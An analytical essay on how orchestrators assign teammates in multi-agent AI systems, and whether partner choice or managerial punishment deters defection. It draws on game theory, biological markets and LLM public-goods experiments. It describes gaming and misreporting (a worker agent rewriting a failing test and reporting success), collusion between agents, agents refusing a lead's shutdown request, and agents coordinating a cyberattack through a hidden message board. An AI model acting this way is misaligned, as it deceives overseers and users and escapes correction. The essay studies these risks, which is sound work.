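# Organizational hierarchy overriding partner choice in teams of AI agents

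## Who decides which AI agents work together

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It reads a task, acts, looks at the result and acts again. Developers now often put several agents on one job. Usually an orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, splits the job, assigns the parts to other agents, called workers, and collects the results. The orchestrator generally chooses a worker's teammates as well as its task, and it can put two workers together regardless of how one has treated the other before. People and many animals can often leave a partner that cheats, and the prospect of losing partners helps deter cheating. A worker that cannot leave lacks that protection, and the orchestrator may or may not provide another.

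Suppose an orchestrator building an online shop pairs worker A with worker B. B writes the code that stores customers' orders, and A writes the billing code that reads them. On its previous job, B could not get a test to pass, so it rewrote the test to pass whatever the code did and submitted the work as finished. If B does this again, A will build on code that doesn't work, and will either fail or spend its effort checking B's half. A might well prefer a different partner, but the orchestrator has already assigned B.

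### How orchestrators form teams

*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes this layout, with an orchestrator above specialised workers, as rapidly becoming dominant in companies. The simplest way to assign the agents is to fix their roles in advance. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a business software system with separate agents for customer records, marketing and messaging. The orchestrator sends each request to the specialist for that domain. Only one agent handles customer records, so any request that needs them goes to that agent.

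Other systems assign tasks by skill. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a developer can define subagents (workers that report back to the main agent) and write a short description of what each is for. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the main agent delegates a task to a subagent when the task matches its description. B's description might read "writes and tests database code", and the faked test would not change it.

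Hierarchies of this kind can get large. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The only structure Anthropic gave the team was one lead and 999 helpers. The lead had instructions to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers had instructions to expect work from the lead. Even so, the agents used a shared database to claim tasks for themselves. Claude Code's agent teams allow something similar: Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that the lead can assign a task, or a teammate that has finished one can pick up the next. This is a choice of task, though, and it settles the choice of partner only by accident. A worker that picks up a task resting on B's code gets B along with it. The guide sets out no way to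 refuse a teammate. (A teammate can, oddly enough, refuse the lead's request to shut down.)

A third method is to route tasks by each agent's record, which at least gives the orchestrator a way to notice what B did. *Σ-Mem* (2026), which proposes a memory of each agent's reliability, traces the idea to systems of the 2000s such as TRAVOS, which estimated how far to trust an agent from its past interactions. The method depends on what goes into the record. In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025), Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues have the orchestrator estimate each agent's chance of being right on a type of task from its count of right and wrong answers, plus a small allowance for prior belief. If B has made twenty submissions and the grader accepted them all, including the fake, a mild prior equivalent to one extra right answer and one extra wrong one puts B's estimate at 21/22,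 or about 0.95. If somebody catches the fake and marks it wrong, the estimate falls to 20/22, or about 0.91. An honest mistake would have lowered the estimate by the same amount, and a fake that nobody catches raises it.

*DART* (2026) goes further and gives trustworthiness a term of its own. The orchestrator scores each worker for each task as

score = λ₁M + λ₂ρM − λ₃L

where M measures how well the worker's skills match the task, ρ is its past trustworthiness, L is its current workload, and the three weights λ add up to 1. It then draws a worker at random, with higher scores more likely to win. Some invented numbers show how this can go. Let the weights be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let B have a skill match of 0.9 and a trustworthiness of only 0.3. A rival, C, has a match of 0.6 and a trustworthiness of 0.9, and both are equally busy. Before the workload penalty B scores 0.53 and C scores 0.46.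 B probably gets the job. The formula also has no term for who else is on the team, so A's history with B counts only in so far as it has lowered B's general score.

Some designs leave more of the choice to the worker agents. In *DRF* (2025), the scheduler favours agents with a good reputation and a low price, but agents decide whether to take part in a task. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent keeps its own table of how reliable its peers are, based on its own experience and, with less weight, on what others report. An agent that can act on such a table has something close to the partner choice that people have.

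### What workers know about each other

Most workers seem to have no such table. A new teammate in a Claude Code team gets the project's general files and a starting prompt from the lead, but not the lead's conversation so far. It can read a file that lists the other members by name, ID and usually a type such as "security-reviewer", but not their past conduct. It could message another member to ask about that member's conduct, but the answer may be unreliable.

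The orchestrator may know little more. Anthropic notes in its developer documentation that each subagent runs in its own fresh conversation and returns only its final message to the parent. If B rewrote the test halfway through and ended with "all tests pass", the parent receives only that final message. A separate checking agent may not catch this either, because Anthropic says the most significant way such checkers fail is to run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success.

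The technology would allow agents to know more about each other's work. In the Fermat experiment, the agents shared notes and a code repository, and a grader checked the proofs they submitted, so a helper could in principle have looked up another's work. Most of these details come from one company's products, and other systems may keep fuller records.

### Defection in two games

Defection means gaining at the expense of a partner or the team, for example by free riding, breaking a promise or passing off faked work. B's trick was also reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

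The usual model for two players is the donation game, a form of the prisoner's dilemma. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) defines it as a game in which a player who cooperates gives up some payoff so that the other player gains a larger amount. Let the loss be 1 and the gain b, with b greater than 1.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | each gets b − 1 | A gets −1, B gets b |
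| A defects | A gets b, B gets −1 | each gets 0 |

B gets 1 more by defecting, whatever A does. The same holds for A, so in a single round two self-interested players both defect and get nothing, although each would have got b − 1 if both had cooperated. In the online shop, the 1 stands for B's effort to make the order code really work, and b stands for the trouble this saves A.

The standard model for larger teams is the public goods game. Each of n workers can put 1 unit into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor r, which is more than 1 but less than n, and divides the result equally among all workers, including those who contributed nothing. With four workers and a factor of 2, each worker has a net gain of 1 if everyone contributes. If only B keeps its unit, B gains 1.5 and the other three gain 0.5 each.

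These payoffs are harder to interpret for a language model than for a person, since an AI agent earns no wages. The nearest equivalent to a loss is probably the computation and turns the agent spends on a task, and the nearest equivalent to a gain is a passing score, either on the task itself or earlier, in training. Results from the two games apply to AI agents only to the extent that these equivalents are accurate.

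### Choice, control and assignment

A has two ways to respond to a partner like B. One is partner control, which means staying in the partnership and responding to defection by withholding cooperation or punishing. Suppose A always cooperates after B has cooperated, but forgives a defection only with probability p. B saves 1 by defecting once, then loses b in the next round with probability 1 − p. B therefore gains nothing by defecting when b(1 − p) is at least 1, that is, when p is no more than 1 − 1/b. If b is 3, A can forgive two defections in three and still give B no reason to defect, provided the game goes on long enough. Withholding cooperation works less well in a public goods game, because it hurts the workers that contributed as well as those that didn't.

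Teams can also form through partner choice, in which agents can select, refuse or leave those they work with. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), a study of simple learning programs, includes a rule under which a pair stays together only if both cooperated. Two of its other rules ignore conduct, with one always keeping the pair together and the other always splitting it up. Similarly, an agent's behaviour has no effect on who its next partner is, whether a team is reshuffled after every task or two workers are locked together.

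Both rules are versions of blind assignment, in which an authority sets the teams without considering past defection. Under informed assignment, the authority uses that record, but it need not remove B. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) separates an agent's reputation, which is its public and verifiable history, from the trust a particular delegator requires for a particular job. It proposes that low-trust agents work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, so an informed orchestrator might keep B on the order code and have somebody rerun the tests. The paper also warns that agents could game their history by choosing low-risk tasks.

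An override is an assignment that stands even though an agent would have refused or left the partner. Whether an assignment is an override is separate from whether it is blind. The orchestrator may know about the fake and still pair A with B because B is the best database programmer available. That assignment is informed, and it is an override if A objects. If neither the orchestrator nor A knows about the fake, the assignment is blind but overrides nothing, since A had no objection to make. Given how little workers learn about each other, I'd guess the second case is more common today, and taking choice away from a worker with no information may do very little harm.

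Suppression is a fall in the true rate of misbehavior. Concealment is a fall in the share of misbehavior that anyone detects or reports, whatever happens to the true rate. Suppose workers fake 20 of every 100 submissions and graders catch 10 of the fakes, but after a reorganization the graders catch only 5. The workers may now fake only 10 submissions, with the graders still catching half (suppression), or they may still fake 20, with the graders catching a quarter (concealment). A manager who sees only the number of fakes caught cannot tell which happened.

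### What counts as the same partner

If the orchestrator relents and promises A that it will never have to work with B again, the scope of that promise is hard to define.

If B is the running instance that faked the test, the promise is empty, because that instance stopped when its job ended. The orchestrator can start a new copy with the same model, instructions and tools, and the copy may have no record of what the first one did. If B is its memory, a new instance that loads B's notes is also B. Claude Code offers this kind of memory as an option, but Hindsight's *Your Claude Code Subagents Don't Share What They Learn* (2026), a blog post from a vendor of shared memory for agents, points out that subagents can't access each other's stores. A therefore could not read B's notes, which may not mention the faked test anyway.

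"B" could also refer to the underlying model rather than one instance of it. Avoiding B would then mean avoiding every copy of that model, possibly including A. Replacing B with another copy that has the same instructions would give A a partner just as likely to fake a test. Bhatt and colleagues prove that when all agents are equally good at everything, choosing among them carefully gives no better accuracy than choosing at random. The same should be true of honesty.

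In practice, software identifies agents by a label. A Claude Code subagent's identity comes from the name in its definition file, so a record of one copy's behavior kept under that name would also apply to every later copy, though none of them took part in it. In *Agentic Communication Networks*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a device address or user account cannot serve as an agent's identity, because one agent may run on several machines and move between them. They want networks to give agents their own identities. That would make it easier to keep a record, but someone would still have to decide whether the record belongs to the instance, the memory or the model.

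The threat of losing partners deters cheating only if whatever decides to cheat bears the loss or takes it into account. An instance that is about to stop running loses nothing if other agents later refuse to work with it. It might still behave well if its instructions mention a lasting record, or if training has taught the model to act as though reputation matters. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, since it describes agents as cooperating efficiently when they can treat each other as tools and struggling when they have to treat each other as distinct, long-lived peers. Agents that treat each other as tools can still drop a bad partner, but there is little reason to expect the threat of being dropped to improve that partner's behavior.

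### Free riding and collusion

So far B has cheated A, but the two could also collude. Agents collude when they break a rule together for their own gain, harming whoever set the rule. If A's job were to review B's code, they could agree that A would approve the faked test so both could finish early.

Letting agents choose their partners may protect them from free riders, but it might also help them find partners to collude with. An agent harmed by a partner's free riding has a reason to leave. Collusion instead harms the orchestrator or its user, so both agents have a reason to stay. For example, a worker that fakes tests would, if it could choose, look for a reviewer that stops after the first test.

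Free riding and collusion may also have different causes. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson expects free riding where training rewards each agent for its apparent share of a joint result, since agents can then earn more reward by claiming credit. Anderson worries more about collusion where training is fully cooperative. OpenAI believes that training its agents to serve under an orchestrator helped make them defer to other agents, and some of those agents went on to coordinate a cyberattack through a hidden message board. If OpenAI is right, training agents to work well under an orchestrator could also make them more willing to help other agents do harm.

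### Three views and the evidence for them

One view is that agents are less likely to defect when their partners can refuse to work with them or leave, so an orchestrator that assigns partners regardless of their preferences removes a deterrent. A second view is that an orchestrator deters defection at least as well as partner choice would if it keeps records and can reassign, restrict or dismiss workers. A third is that hierarchy mostly hides misbehavior, because workers who can't change partners and who answer to a manager have less reason to report what they see.

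Direct evidence would come from an experiment comparing teams of language-model agents that chose their partners with teams that had the same kinds of partner imposed on them. Some of the agents would need to be known defectors, and the experimenters would need to measure both how much cheating occurred and how much was detected. No such experiment seems to have been published. Manuals and engineering reports directly document how orchestrators form teams, but they do not test what happens when a worker would have preferred to refuse a partner.

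The rest of the evidence is indirect. Game theory shows what follows if agents respond to payoffs in a given way, but not whether language models respond that way. Experiments on people involve real choices between partners, but people remember who cheated them and are still around later to face the consequences of their own cheating. Experiments on language-model agents come closer to the case of A and B, but they tend to vary one factor at a time, such as whether the workers can see that they have an orchestrator, and to leave out partner choice.

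## The case for choice: a partner who can leave deters defection

If the workers building the online shop could choose their partners, B would have a reason not to fake the test, because A could refuse to work with it again. Partner choice would also help even if it deterred no one. If cooperators leave defectors and stay with each other, defectors end up mostly with other defectors and have few victims left. An orchestrator that assigns teams blindly loses both effects.

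### Biological markets

Biologists studying cooperation used to ask mainly how an animal can stop its partner from cheating, and their standard model was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Noë and Hammerstein (1994) pointed out in *Biological Markets* that this model assumes chance or some outside mechanism forms the pairs. That is reasonable for the owners of neighbouring territories, who usually can't choose each other, but many animals can compare several partners and take the best. For these cases, Noë and Hammerstein proposed a market model in which two classes of traders exchange different goods, and members of the class in less demand have to outbid each other.

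They illustrate this with an imaginary snake that guards a nest in the desert. A bird lays her eggs there too and shades all the eggs with her tail. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. The bird can raise six eggs of her own if she gets the nest, but growing a short tail reduces her gain by the equivalent of one egg, and a long tail by three. If only one bird applies, the snake does better to accept her whatever the length of her tail, so the bird grows a short one.

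If two birds apply, the snake takes the one with the longer tail, or picks at random if their tails are equal. If her rival has a short tail, a bird with a short tail has an even chance of the nest and an expected payoff of 2, while a bird with a long tail gets the nest and a payoff of 3. If her rival has a long tail, a long tail gives her 0 and a short one gives her −1. A long tail gives a higher payoff in either case, so both birds grow one, and six of the snake's eggs survive instead of four without the snake punishing either bird.

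If a business system has only one agent for customer records, the other agents have to accept whatever quality of work they get. A second records agent would help if somebody could choose between the two based on the quality of their work. The orchestrator could choose, but it would need to see that quality. The argument for letting workers choose is that they often see it first. For example, a worker discovers that another agent's code doesn't work by trying to use it, while the orchestrator may only have read "all tests pass".

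Market pressure affects real animals too, though the evidence concerns the terms of the exchange more than honesty. *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force* reports that when a cleaner fish ignores its clients, the fish it serves, those with access to several cleaners usually don't queue or return, while those with only one cleaning station do. *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps* describes an experiment in which subordinate wasps foraged less for their group when they had more alternatives elsewhere. A worker agent in high demand might similarly get away with doing less.

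Noë and Hammerstein deliberately left cheating out of their model. They noted that switching partners can punish a cheat but can also help the cheat escape before the victim retaliates. Hammerstein and Noë (2016) were more confident two decades later, writing in *Biological trade and markets* that the mere possibility of choosing partners stabilizes many exchanges in which cheating would otherwise be possible.

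Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, object that many laboratory games with human players use "forced-play", in which players can neither choose whom they play with nor leave. In ordinary life people usually can do both, which gives them a reason to help strangers, since a small favor takes little effort and can show whether someone would make a good partner. But these games are a fairly good model of an orchestrated team, where worker agents can't choose their partners either. If people behave worse in the laboratory because they can't choose, worker agents may behave worse in their actual work for the same reason.

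### A repeated game with an exit

*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) models both leaving and retaliation, which is necessary to find out whether exit helps cheats more than it hurts them. Two players meet and play the donation game, again with a cost of 1 and a benefit of b. After each round, the partnership survives outside events with probability δ. If δ is 0.9 and neither player leaves, a partnership lasts ten rounds on average.

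Either player can also leave after any round. Players without a partner enter a matching pool, which pairs them at random before the next round. They learn nothing about a new partner's past, so a defector can lose the partner it has cheated but can't get a bad reputation. Because the pool also includes players who have just left a partner or been left by one, it is not a random sample of the population.

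Each player's strategy is an automaton, a machine with a few states. Each state stands for one move (cooperate, defect or leave), and the partner's response determines the next state. The strategy c₁, for example, defects in the first round, cooperates from the second, and leaves if the partner defects at any point after the first. Automata can approximate any strategy, so the researchers did not need to decide in advance which ones would compete.

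They then simulated evolution in a population of 100. Strategies that earned more produced more copies, and occasional mutations introduced new strategies. In some simulations the automata could only cooperate or defect, and in others they could also leave. The researchers varied b from 1 to 6 and δ from 0.01 to 0.95. For every combination, there was at least as much cooperation when automata could leave as when they couldn't, and the average over the whole range was 42% higher. That figure would have been larger if they had stopped at b = 5 and a little smaller if they had gone on to 7.

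Part of the gain came from populations escaping universal defection sooner. When players cannot leave, someone has to risk cooperating first, which is worthwhile only if partnerships last long enough. The option to leave lets players use staying as a signal. In a population where everyone defects, a strategy of defecting and then leaving does no worse than any other, so it can spread by chance. A player with a new strategy can then defect once, stay, and cooperate only if its partner has stayed too. This strategy loses nothing against partners that leave and gains when two players using it meet, however short partnerships tend to be.

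### What an override takes away

A calculation under the same rules shows when an override makes defection advantageous. The numbers are not from Graser and colleagues, although two of them follow directly from their formulas. Suppose b = 3, δ = 0.9, and nearly everyone plays c₁. These residents earn nothing in the first round of a partnership and b − 1 = 2 in each later round. At any time, one partnership in ten is in its first round, so the residents average δ(b − 1) = 1.8 per round.

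Now add a single player that always defects. It earns nothing in the first round with a new partner. With probability 0.9 the partnership survives to the second round, where the partner cooperates and the defector earns 3. Its expected gain so far is 2.7, and what happens next depends on what the partner can do:

- If the partner leaves, the partnership has lasted 1.9 rounds on average, and the defector starts again with somebody new. Its average is δb/(1 + δ), or 1.42.
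- If the partner can't leave but defects from then on, the defector earns nothing more until outside events end the partnership. Its average is δ(1 − δ)b, or 0.27.
- If the partner can't leave and has orders to keep cooperating, the defector earns 3 in every round after the first. Its average is δb, or 2.7.

Assigned partnerships remove the deterrent to defection only when they block retaliation as well as exit, because defection beats the residents' payoff of 1.8 only if the partner has to stay and keep cooperating. If the override blocks exit but allows retaliation, defection yields even less than it does with free exit, since the defector is stuck with a partner that will never cooperate with it again.

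Orchestrators probably often block both. A's instructions are to write the billing code. If A retaliated by writing it badly, A would fail its task and harm an innocent user. As long as A follows its instructions, B can keep cheating it.

An orchestrator could still insist on some unwelcome pairings without removing the deterrent. Suppose A asks to leave each time B exploits it, and keeps cooperating whenever the orchestrator refuses. With the same numbers, defection stops paying once the orchestrator grants at least five in nine of these requests. Or suppose A can never leave but can sometimes hold back its effort after B has exploited it. The earlier limit on how often A can forgive then falls only from 67% to 63%, because a partnership may now end before A responds.

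The threat of leaving also works only if the partnership would otherwise last. It deters a lone defector only if δ(b − 1) is at least 1, so with b = 3 a partnership needs at least a 50% chance of surviving each round. Two workers that meet for a single exchange have no chance of a second round, so the threat does not deter either of them.

Leaving and retaliating compare differently when defectors are common. Suppose half the population always defects and the other half plays c₁. Partnerships between two cooperators last ten rounds on average, and mixed ones last 1.9. At any moment, about 84% of cooperators therefore have a cooperating partner, compared with 50% if nobody can leave. Graser and colleagues call this sorting "assortment". The table adds the effect of assortment to the earlier figures, and all values are average payoffs per round.

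| What an exploited partner does | A lone defector earns | Cooperators earn when half defect | Defectors earn when half defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 1.42 | 1.44 | 0.23 |
| Stays and defects | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Stays and keeps cooperating | 2.70 | 0.45 | 1.35 |

A rare defector does worst when its partners retaliate, but cooperators gain their largest lead by leaving when defectors are common. Forced cooperation puts defectors ahead whether they are rare or common. Graser and colleagues also prove that when both responses are available, players that punish by leaving always do better than those that punish by defecting, except in populations where defection is already winning.

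### Defect and run

The residents in this example begin every partnership by defecting because free exit forces them to do this or something like it. If everyone cooperated from the first round, a player could defect, leave, and do the same to its next partner, earning 3 in every round while honest players earned 2. So with free exit and no information about a new partner's past, there is no equilibrium in which everyone cooperates from the start. Such equilibria do exist when players can't leave, because the victim can retaliate.

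This is a serious objection to partner choice. *Game theory in biology*, a review, makes the same point about cheats that rapidly exploit one partner after another, and suggests better detection of cheats and a penalty for switching partners as remedies. The residents' uncooperative first round acts as such a penalty because every new partnership begins with a loss, though it also lowers the residents' own average from 2 to 1.8.

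The loss grows when cooperation is less valuable. In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) study a related game in which partners agree on a sequence of moves and start again whenever their moves differ. They show that stable cooperation has to begin with a "hazing period" of mutual defection. In the donation game, very patient players need at least 1/(b − 1) + 1 rounds of hazing, rounded down, which is one round if b is 3 but three if b is 1.5. Evolving populations also tend to settle on longer hazing periods than they need, because a wider range of starting populations leads to the longer ones.

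For AI agents, the equivalent of hazing might be a small trial job that somebody checks in full before the new partners depend on each other. This would take a lot of work if every pairing were new. A record of past conduct could make the trial unnecessary, since an agent that cheated and left would still have the cheating on its record. Graser and colleagues left such records out to isolate the effect of leaving, and they suggest that more information could strengthen partner choice. Current worker agents seem to have little information about each other, so giving them only the freedom to leave would encourage them to defect and move on to new partners.

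However, blind assignment doesn't solve this problem either. If an orchestrator reshuffles its teams after every job, B gets a new victim before A can respond, without having to leave. In the simulations, players could leave but knew nothing about new partners, and the benefits of exit still outweighed the help it gave to cheats.

### When everyone refuses everyone

Free refusal can also leave everyone without a partner. In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues simulated 30 players that each kept a running estimate of what a game with every other player was worth. After a game, the new estimate was 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times the latest payoff. Each player made offers to the partner it rated highest and refused anyone it rated below 1.6.

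Mutual cooperation paid 3, mutual defection paid 1, and a player that cooperated with a defector got 0. All estimates started at 3. If a new partner defected on a cooperator, the cooperator's estimate of that partner fell to 2.1, which was still tolerable. A second defection lowered it to 1.47, and the cooperator refused to play with that partner again.

Under these rules most populations evolved to cooperate, either fully or after a single defection against each other player, and they did better on average than populations with random partners. Results were worse when players forgave less. When the weight on the old estimate was cut from 0.7 to 0.4, one early defection lowered the estimate to 1.2 and ended the relationship. Some populations then became "wallflower ecologies", in which players defect against each other a few times, refuse all further games and end up alone. Wallflower ecologies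 also appeared when players earned nearly as much from refusals or from sitting out as from cooperating.

When the tolerance threshold could evolve, it rose to about 2.1 on average, around the point where a single early defection ends a relationship. These populations generally earned less than those with the threshold fixed at 1.6, partly because agents in some of them had become wallflowers, with no one to play with.

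Agents that are free to refuse each other could similarly leave the online shop with order code that nobody will work on. This is a good reason to let an orchestrator override some refusals, particularly if an agent loses little by sitting idle. Larger groups might need fewer overrides. When Ashlock and colleagues doubled the population to 60 and gave the players more time to try each other out, the wallflower ecologies disappeared at two settings that had produced them.

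### Programs that learn to choose

All of these models simulate evolution, so successful strategies produce more copies of themselves. Researchers have also tested partner choice with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. This is closer to how developers train AI agents, though the programs in these studies were tiny compared with a language model.

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), each agent saw what the others had done in their last game and then picked one to play with. Agents paired at random quickly learned to defect and never learned to cooperate. Agents that could choose their partners began by learning to find cooperators and exploit them. Exploitation fell only after agents learned to respond to defection with defection. By about 15,000 episodes of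 training, a large majority of games ended in mutual cooperation.

Agents in this experiment could pick a partner but could not refuse one that had picked them, so an agent chosen by a defector could defend itself only by retaliating. Cooperation seems to have required both choice and retaliation, which fits the calculation above, where choice without any way to respond to a cheat mostly helped cheats find victims.

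Earlier experiments had found that people cooperate more when they can change partners, but had not shown how players learn to do so. In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023) gave each of two agents two neural networks, one for deciding whether to cooperate and one for deciding whether to stay connected. When both agents learned everything from scratch, they ended up defecting, even if they could disconnect in every round.

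The researchers then fixed one agent to always cooperate. Its partner learned to exploit it, and cooperation collapsed when the cooperator could disconnect only every second round or not at all. When it could disconnect every round, it learned to be selective, connecting 63% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 40% after a defection, and cooperation recovered. Fixing one agent to cut off defectors, without also fixing it to cooperate, produced no cooperation, so ostracism protected existing cooperation but didn't start it. The experiment may understate the value of leaving because it had only two agents, so a cooperator that disconnected had no other partner.

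*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* proves when leaving helps. Its learners have only a probability of cooperating and no memory, so they can't retaliate. Under both rules that ignore conduct, the population ends in pure defection whatever its starting point. Splitting a pair after any defection can raise cooperation, but only if the players differ enough in their probability of cooperating. In two-round games, b times the variance in that probability must exceed twice the cost of cooperating.

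If every player is equally likely to cooperate, the variance is zero and a new partner is no better than the old one. Teams made up of copies of one model may be close to this, so partner choice is more useful in teams whose members behave differently, for example because they run on different models.

There is little evidence on whether language models respond to the prospect of losing a partner. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), language models could end a match and move on to a new opponent, but the study did not examine partner selection in depth. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares fixed partners with shuffled ones. People cooperated in 56.1% of their decisions with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled partners. The largest fall for any language model was from 93% to 88%, and some cooperated more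 with shuffled partners. If models cooperate about as much with a partner they will soon lose, the threat of losing one may do little to deter defection.

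## The case for assignment: a manager can suppress defection

If language models barely respond to the prospect of losing a partner, giving worker agents the freedom to leave may not achieve much. The alternative is to rely on the orchestrator, on the view that a good manager deters cheating at least as well as partner choice does, without having to break up the team.

The orchestrator collects results from every worker, so it can compare B's work with other agents' work and with B's own earlier jobs, while A knows only how B has treated A. The orchestrator can also punish B alone, by fining it, restricting it or giving it less important work, and the job still gets done. A worker that punishes B by withholding its effort hurts the whole team. If the orchestrator keeps B on the team and records what B did, no agent ends up without a partner and B can't leave its record behind by changing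 partners.

Workers could also punish each other, which works well among people. In a public goods game, letting human players pay to fine each other raises final-round contributions by about twelve tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes the same experiment with language models, where the option to punish did not increase cooperation at any model size. Agents that contributed more tended to be punished more, and being punished in one round had almost no effect on how much an agent punished others in the next. If workers are this bad at policing each other, the case for giving the job to a manager is stronger, although the manager will usually be a language model too.

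### The Hierarchical Game

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests managers in the Hierarchical Game. Five agents, in most experiments copies of one model, play a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each agent gets 20 tokens a round and can contribute any number of them. The multiplier is 1.6, so each token contributed returns 0.32 to every player. The agents are instructed to maximize their own earnings.

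In most versions, one of the five agents is the manager. It contributes like the others, but it sees what each agent gave, while the workers see only the total. Each round, it can spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on punishment and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent takes 3 from the target or gives the target 3. The manager may be fixed for the whole game, elected every five rounds, or rotated every round. Nobody can leave the group, so the game tests the effect of a manager's authority but doesn't compare it with partner choice.

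### What it takes to deter a free rider

The rules of the game let us calculate how much punishment is enough, though Seyedin and colleagues do not do so. If all five agents contribute all 20 of their tokens, each ends the round with 32. A worker that contributes nothing while the others contribute everything keeps its 20 tokens and receives 0.32 × 80 = 25.6 from the pot, for a total of 45.6. It therefore gains 13.6 tokens by free riding. The gain is the same whatever the others contribute, because the 20 tokens it keeps would have returned only 6.4 to it.

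The manager has to spend about 4.5 tokens to cancel one free rider's gain of 13.6, because each token it spends removes three. Its budget of 10 is enough for two free riders (about 9.1 tokens) but not three (13.6). If three workers defect together and the manager splits its budget evenly, each loses 10 tokens and is still 3.6 ahead.

A manager could do better by announcing the order in which it will punish defectors. The worker at the top of the list knows it will be punished if it defects, so it contributes. The second worker is then first in line, so it contributes too, and so on down the list. This works only if the workers believe the announcement and follow the reasoning. The manager could also use rewards. If it spends 2.5 tokens on rewarding each of four workers that contributes and 2.5 on punishing each that doesn't, the difference between contributing and free riding is 15 tokens,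 enough to deter all four at once. But it then spends 10 tokens in every round in which everyone contributes, and ends up with 22, only 2 more than if nobody had contributed.

Punishment is cheaper because the manager spends nothing when the threat works. Carrying out the threat is also usually in the manager's interest. Each free rider costs the manager 6.4 tokens a round, so spending 4.5 tokens on punishment pays off within one round if the worker then starts contributing. In the last round, punishment can't recover any tokens, so a purely selfish manager would leave free riders unpunished. Nobody can punish the manager, and it gains the same 13.6 tokens if it free rides itself.

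This assumes that the manager sees every defection, as it does in the game. If it instead catches each one with probability q, and uses its whole budget to punish a lone defector when it catches it, the defector's expected loss is 30q, so the threat works as long as q is at least 0.45. With two defectors, q has to be about 0.7, even if the manager uses its whole budget on whichever one it catches. A manager with a large enough budget can therefore miss many defections and still deter them, but an orchestrator that reads only "all tests pass" may miss too many for the threat to work.

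### How much of the cooperation came from the manager

Without a manager, and with no way to send messages, Grok cooperated 16% of the time and Qwen never did. With a manager, Grok's cooperation rose to 100% and Qwen's to between 56% and 76%, depending on the type of manager. Qwen still broke between 13% and 33% of its promises. Seyedin and colleagues counted a promise as broken if the agent's contribution missed the stated amount by more than 5 tokens or 25%.

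Teams cooperated most under fixed managers, followed by elected and then rotating ones. This supports the case for assignment because an orchestrator is usually a fixed manager, though rotation might still help against collusion. However, the ranking isn't very firm. Teams of GPT-4o earned more per agent under rotating managers than under fixed ones (305 tokens against 279). Elected managers were also nearly fixed, since single-model teams never voted a manager out in 27 elections and mixed teams did so in 4 of 48.

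A bigger problem is that the groups at 100% differed from those at 16% both in having a manager and in being able to send public and private messages. In groups that could send messages but had no manager, Grok cooperated 95% of the time and Qwen 62%, so most of the improvement seems to come from messaging.

The measure of cooperation is also generous, because any contribution above zero counts. An agent that gives 1 token out of 20 in every round has a cooperation rate of 100%. Mean contributions show more:

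| Model | No manager, no messages | No manager, messages | Elected manager, messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 19.9 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 9.95 | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.7 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 18.5 | 19.8 |
| Grok 3 | 0.4 | 19.0 | 18.9 |

The comparison is imperfect because the last column comes from groups whose manager paid 3 tokens a round to hold the job. These five models gave an average of 16.5 tokens without a manager and 17.0 with one. Under a manager, GPT-4o gave about 50% more, Claude gave less, and Grok, the model that a manager supposedly reformed, gave the same amount.

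Small differences in these numbers mean little. Seyedin and colleagues ran each setup between two and five times and report no measure of spread. They also ran the condition with no manager and no messages in two experiments. Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in the first and 55.5% in the second, while DeepSeek cooperated 64% and 97% of the time. All six models are well behind those in use in late 2026.

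### Mixed teams and borrowed managers

The best evidence for managers comes from teams of five different models. With an elected manager, all six possible combinations cooperated 99% to 100% of the time. Seyedin and colleagues then ran the same combinations without a manager, but with the same freedom to send messages. The team without Qwen still cooperated 99.5% of the time, while the five teams with Qwen fell to between 80.5% and 90%. Since only the manager changed, having one raised cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the teams that included Qwen, a committed defector.

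Seyedin and colleagues conclude that peers can contain one defector without a manager, but not two. Four copies of Claude kept a single Qwen cooperating almost all the time, while in teams with both Qwen and Grok, both drifted towards contributing nothing by round 20. But the team that had Qwen and no Grok also fell, to 85.5%, and its other members included DeepSeek and Gemini, which cooperate less reliably than Claude. How much a team needs a manager probably depends on how reliably the other members cooperate, as well as on the number of defectors. An authority could also group workers by their past contributions, but the managers in this game could not influence who was on the team.

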